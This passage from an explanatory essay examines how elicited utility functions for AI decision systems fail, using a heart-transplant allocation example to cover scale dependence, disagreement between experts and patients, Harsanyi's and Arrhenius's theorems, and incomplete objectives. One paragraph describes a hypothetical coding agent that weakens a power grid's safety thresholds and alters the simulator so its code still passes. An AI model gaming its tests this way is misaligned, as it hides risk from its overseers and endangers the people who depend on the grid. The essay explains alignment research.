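A system that maximises the average chooses the fast policy, and one that maximises the worst case chooses the safe policy. Minimising the greatest regret favours the fast policy, by 0.2 to 0.3.

However, the average and the worst case are meaningful only if the two utilities share a scale. Doubling the figures in the safety column doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it raises the safe policy's average to 0.9 and the fast policy's to 0.85, so the average rule now favours the safe policy. The worst-case rule switches to the fast policy, whose lowest figure is now 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the safe policy. A rule that rejects a policy only when another is better on every utility doesn't need a common scale, but here it rejects neither. The system then has to ask the expert or look for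 a third policy that both utilities favour.

### People who disagree

The problem of scale also arises when the utilities belong to different people. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different respondents agreed on 73% of all possible pairs of patients, and models fitted to separate sessions of the same respondent agreed on 80%. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers fitted each between-person model to all of a respondent's sessions but each within-person model to a single session, and models fitted to so few answers vary by chance. A simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 89% agreement between sessions.

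Experts may also differ systematically from the people affected. A surgeon knows more than a patient about survival after a transplant but less about what it is like to wait for one. Measuring the surgeon's preferences more accurately won't reveal the patient's.

Zilberstein and colleagues dealt with disagreement by scaling each person's weights to add up to 1, then averaging them across people. This assumes that moving every feature from its worst value to its best matters equally to everyone. The researchers choose the worst and best values, and their choice can affect the result.

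Suppose waiting-list deaths range from 12% to 8% and the mean wait from ten months to six. A surgeon gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a patient gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average weights are 0.5 each, so the group treats one percentage point of deaths as equal to one month of waiting. The researchers then extend the range of waits down to two months. Nobody's preferences change, but the surgeon's weights become 0.67 and 0.33 and the patient's become 0.11 and 0.89. The average weights are now 0.39 for deaths and 0.61 for waiting. Dividing them by the ranges of four percentage points and eight months shows that the group now treats one percentage point of deaths as equal to 1.27 months of waiting.

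The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities rather than multiplying them or taking the lowest. But it doesn't determine the weights, so it can't justify equal weights on a scale the researchers chose. It also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, but surgeons and patients may disagree about the risks as well as about what matters.

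The conditions may also be the wrong standard for a group's preferences. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one donor heart and would benefit equally. An equally weighted sum of utilities rates a coin toss between them as highly as giving the heart to the first patient, but many people would think the toss fairer. Designers could include the procedure's fairness in the description of the outcome, but they would have to ask people about it.

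Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further and argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a single definite objective at all. His evidence comes from population ethics, where philosophers have shown that some widely shared principles contradict each other. He discusses several proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest uses four principles, which invented welfare levels make easier to follow:

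1. Some population in which everyone has a very high welfare of 100 is at least as good as any population in which everyone has a very low positive welfare, such as 3.
2. Raising everyone in the first population to 101 and adding people with a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse.
3. If the number of added people is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone in the enlarged population to have a welfare of 2.
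4. It is better still if they all have a welfare of 3.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the large population at 3 is better than the original population at 100, which contradicts step 1. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. Learning the ranking from people's choices doesn't help, because their choices will reflect the same conflict.

Eckersley proposes that the system leave some comparisons undecided, or assign probabilities to them, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must remain undecided. If only one were undecided, the system could infer it from the others by transitivity.

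The proof compares populations of very different sizes, so it has little direct bearing on how to allocate a fixed number of hearts. Eckersley conjectures that objectives such as freedom, fairness and well-being will often conflict in a similar way. Some philosophers also reject his premise and accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. His argument is more convincing as a warning against hiding disagreement. When experts and patients rank two policies in opposite orders, averaging hides the disagreement, whereas leaving the comparison undecided shows the designers that somebody must decide.

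Eckersley lists several things the system could do in the meantime, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but concedes that none is ideal. For transplant policy, it seems reasonable to calculate the best policy separately for experts and for patients. If the same policy does well for both, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If not, an accountable body can decide how much weight to give each group.

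### Features that nobody asked about

Even when everyone in a group agrees, the utility function elicited from them can be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that optimising an objective that covers only some of the features people care about can lower true utility without bound.

Suppose a hospital divides ten units of staff time between surgery, x, and aftercare, y. The true utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the interviewer asked only about surgery, so the system maximises ln x.

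| Surgery | Aftercare | Elicited utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the hospital did need more surgery. After the midpoint, each further increase in surgery loses more in aftercare than it gains in surgery. The elicited utility keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A test early in training would also have missed it, because at that point the hospital was doing better than before.

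The loss is unlimited only if the two features compete for the same resource, the objective always rewards more surgery, aftercare has no minimum level, and the harm from losing it has no limit. If the law required one unit of aftercare, true utility could not fall below 2.20 as the system shifted staff to surgery. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the loss can't be unlimited either, though the system may still reach the worst possible outcome.

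Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to prevent such failures. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that produce them. Most elicited utilities fit this definition. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Because most power cuts are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. Power cuts become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

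In their model, the designer has a true reward for every outcome but can give the agent only an approximation. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected approximate reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve if nobody used any information about the environment or the true reward to choose it. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and does no further good or harm.
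- The primordial value is the best true value that a capable agent can achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people.

Marklund and colleagues define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V between these baselines. They prove that an objective can keep a fully capable agent above the threshold only if it contains at least this much information about the true reward:

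(1/p) · [V·log₂(V/q) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits.

Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains. The number p measures attainability. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The bracket roughly reflects how much information it takes to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the possibility that this outcome is impossible to achieve, in which case the designer has to supply alternatives until the agent finds one it can reach.

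With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket equals 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A pairwise comparison with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits, so this would take about 1.5 billion questions, compared with the 40 that the average respondent answered in the heart transplant survey.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that her preferences contain no information about which outcome distributions the agent can achieve. Most importantly, it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a similar one. Elicitation depends on the opposite. If an expert's utility is a weighted sum of six known features, five numbers determine her preferences over every outcome, and 40 answers can be enough.

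Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, different groups are still independent, and p is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may remain tiny in environments without randomness, provided that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

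The bound depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, p is one in a million and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them with probability 0.63, and the bound falls to about 4 bits. Real outcomes probably fall between these two cases. The theorem therefore shows that catastrophe follows if preferences are sufficiently irregular, but not that human preferences are that irregular.

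Marklund and colleagues mainly propose limiting the agent's capability. They prove that, however little information the designer provides, some approximate reward and some degree of optimisation will do better than the contemporary value. The proof assumes that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that the policies that seemed equally good at the start don't all have the same true value. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained system close to its starting policy or by stopping training early. In the hospital example, this would mean stopping when surgery reaches five units. But the theorem doesn't show where to stop, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small.

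They also suggest that the agent keep learning what people want while it operates, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes when it is uncertain. Keswani and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also favoured updating an incomplete objective. This would probably have corrected the mistake in the hospital example, because a doctor who saw patients going without aftercare could have reported it. It helps less if the first sign of a mistake is a blackout or an irreversible disaster. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would be enough.

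### What more questions can fix

Asking more questions mainly helps with random errors, because independent errors tend to cancel out. It doesn't remove biases such as framing effects or probability weighting.

Surveying more people makes an average more precise but doesn't reduce disagreement. In the heart transplant survey, the mean weight on biologically disadvantaged patients has a standard error of about 0.03, and a survey of 400 similar people would reduce it to 0.008. Their individual weights would vary just as much, and the survey still couldn't determine how much each person's view should count. Asking an expert more questions can show where they are undecided, but the designers will still need a rule for those cases.

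If the elicited utility function omits a feature, changing the kind of question helps more than asking more questions of the same kind. A thousand more comparisons of deaths and waiting times would never reveal that patients lack aftercare. An interviewer is more likely to discover this if she shows doctors and patients a full description of what the optimised policy does and asks what they dislike about it. She should repeat this whenever the policy changes substantially, because a new policy may damage something that the previous one didn't affect. These interviews still can't reveal harms that nobody recognises or that appear only years later, so it is safer to also limit how far the system can move from familiar outcomes.
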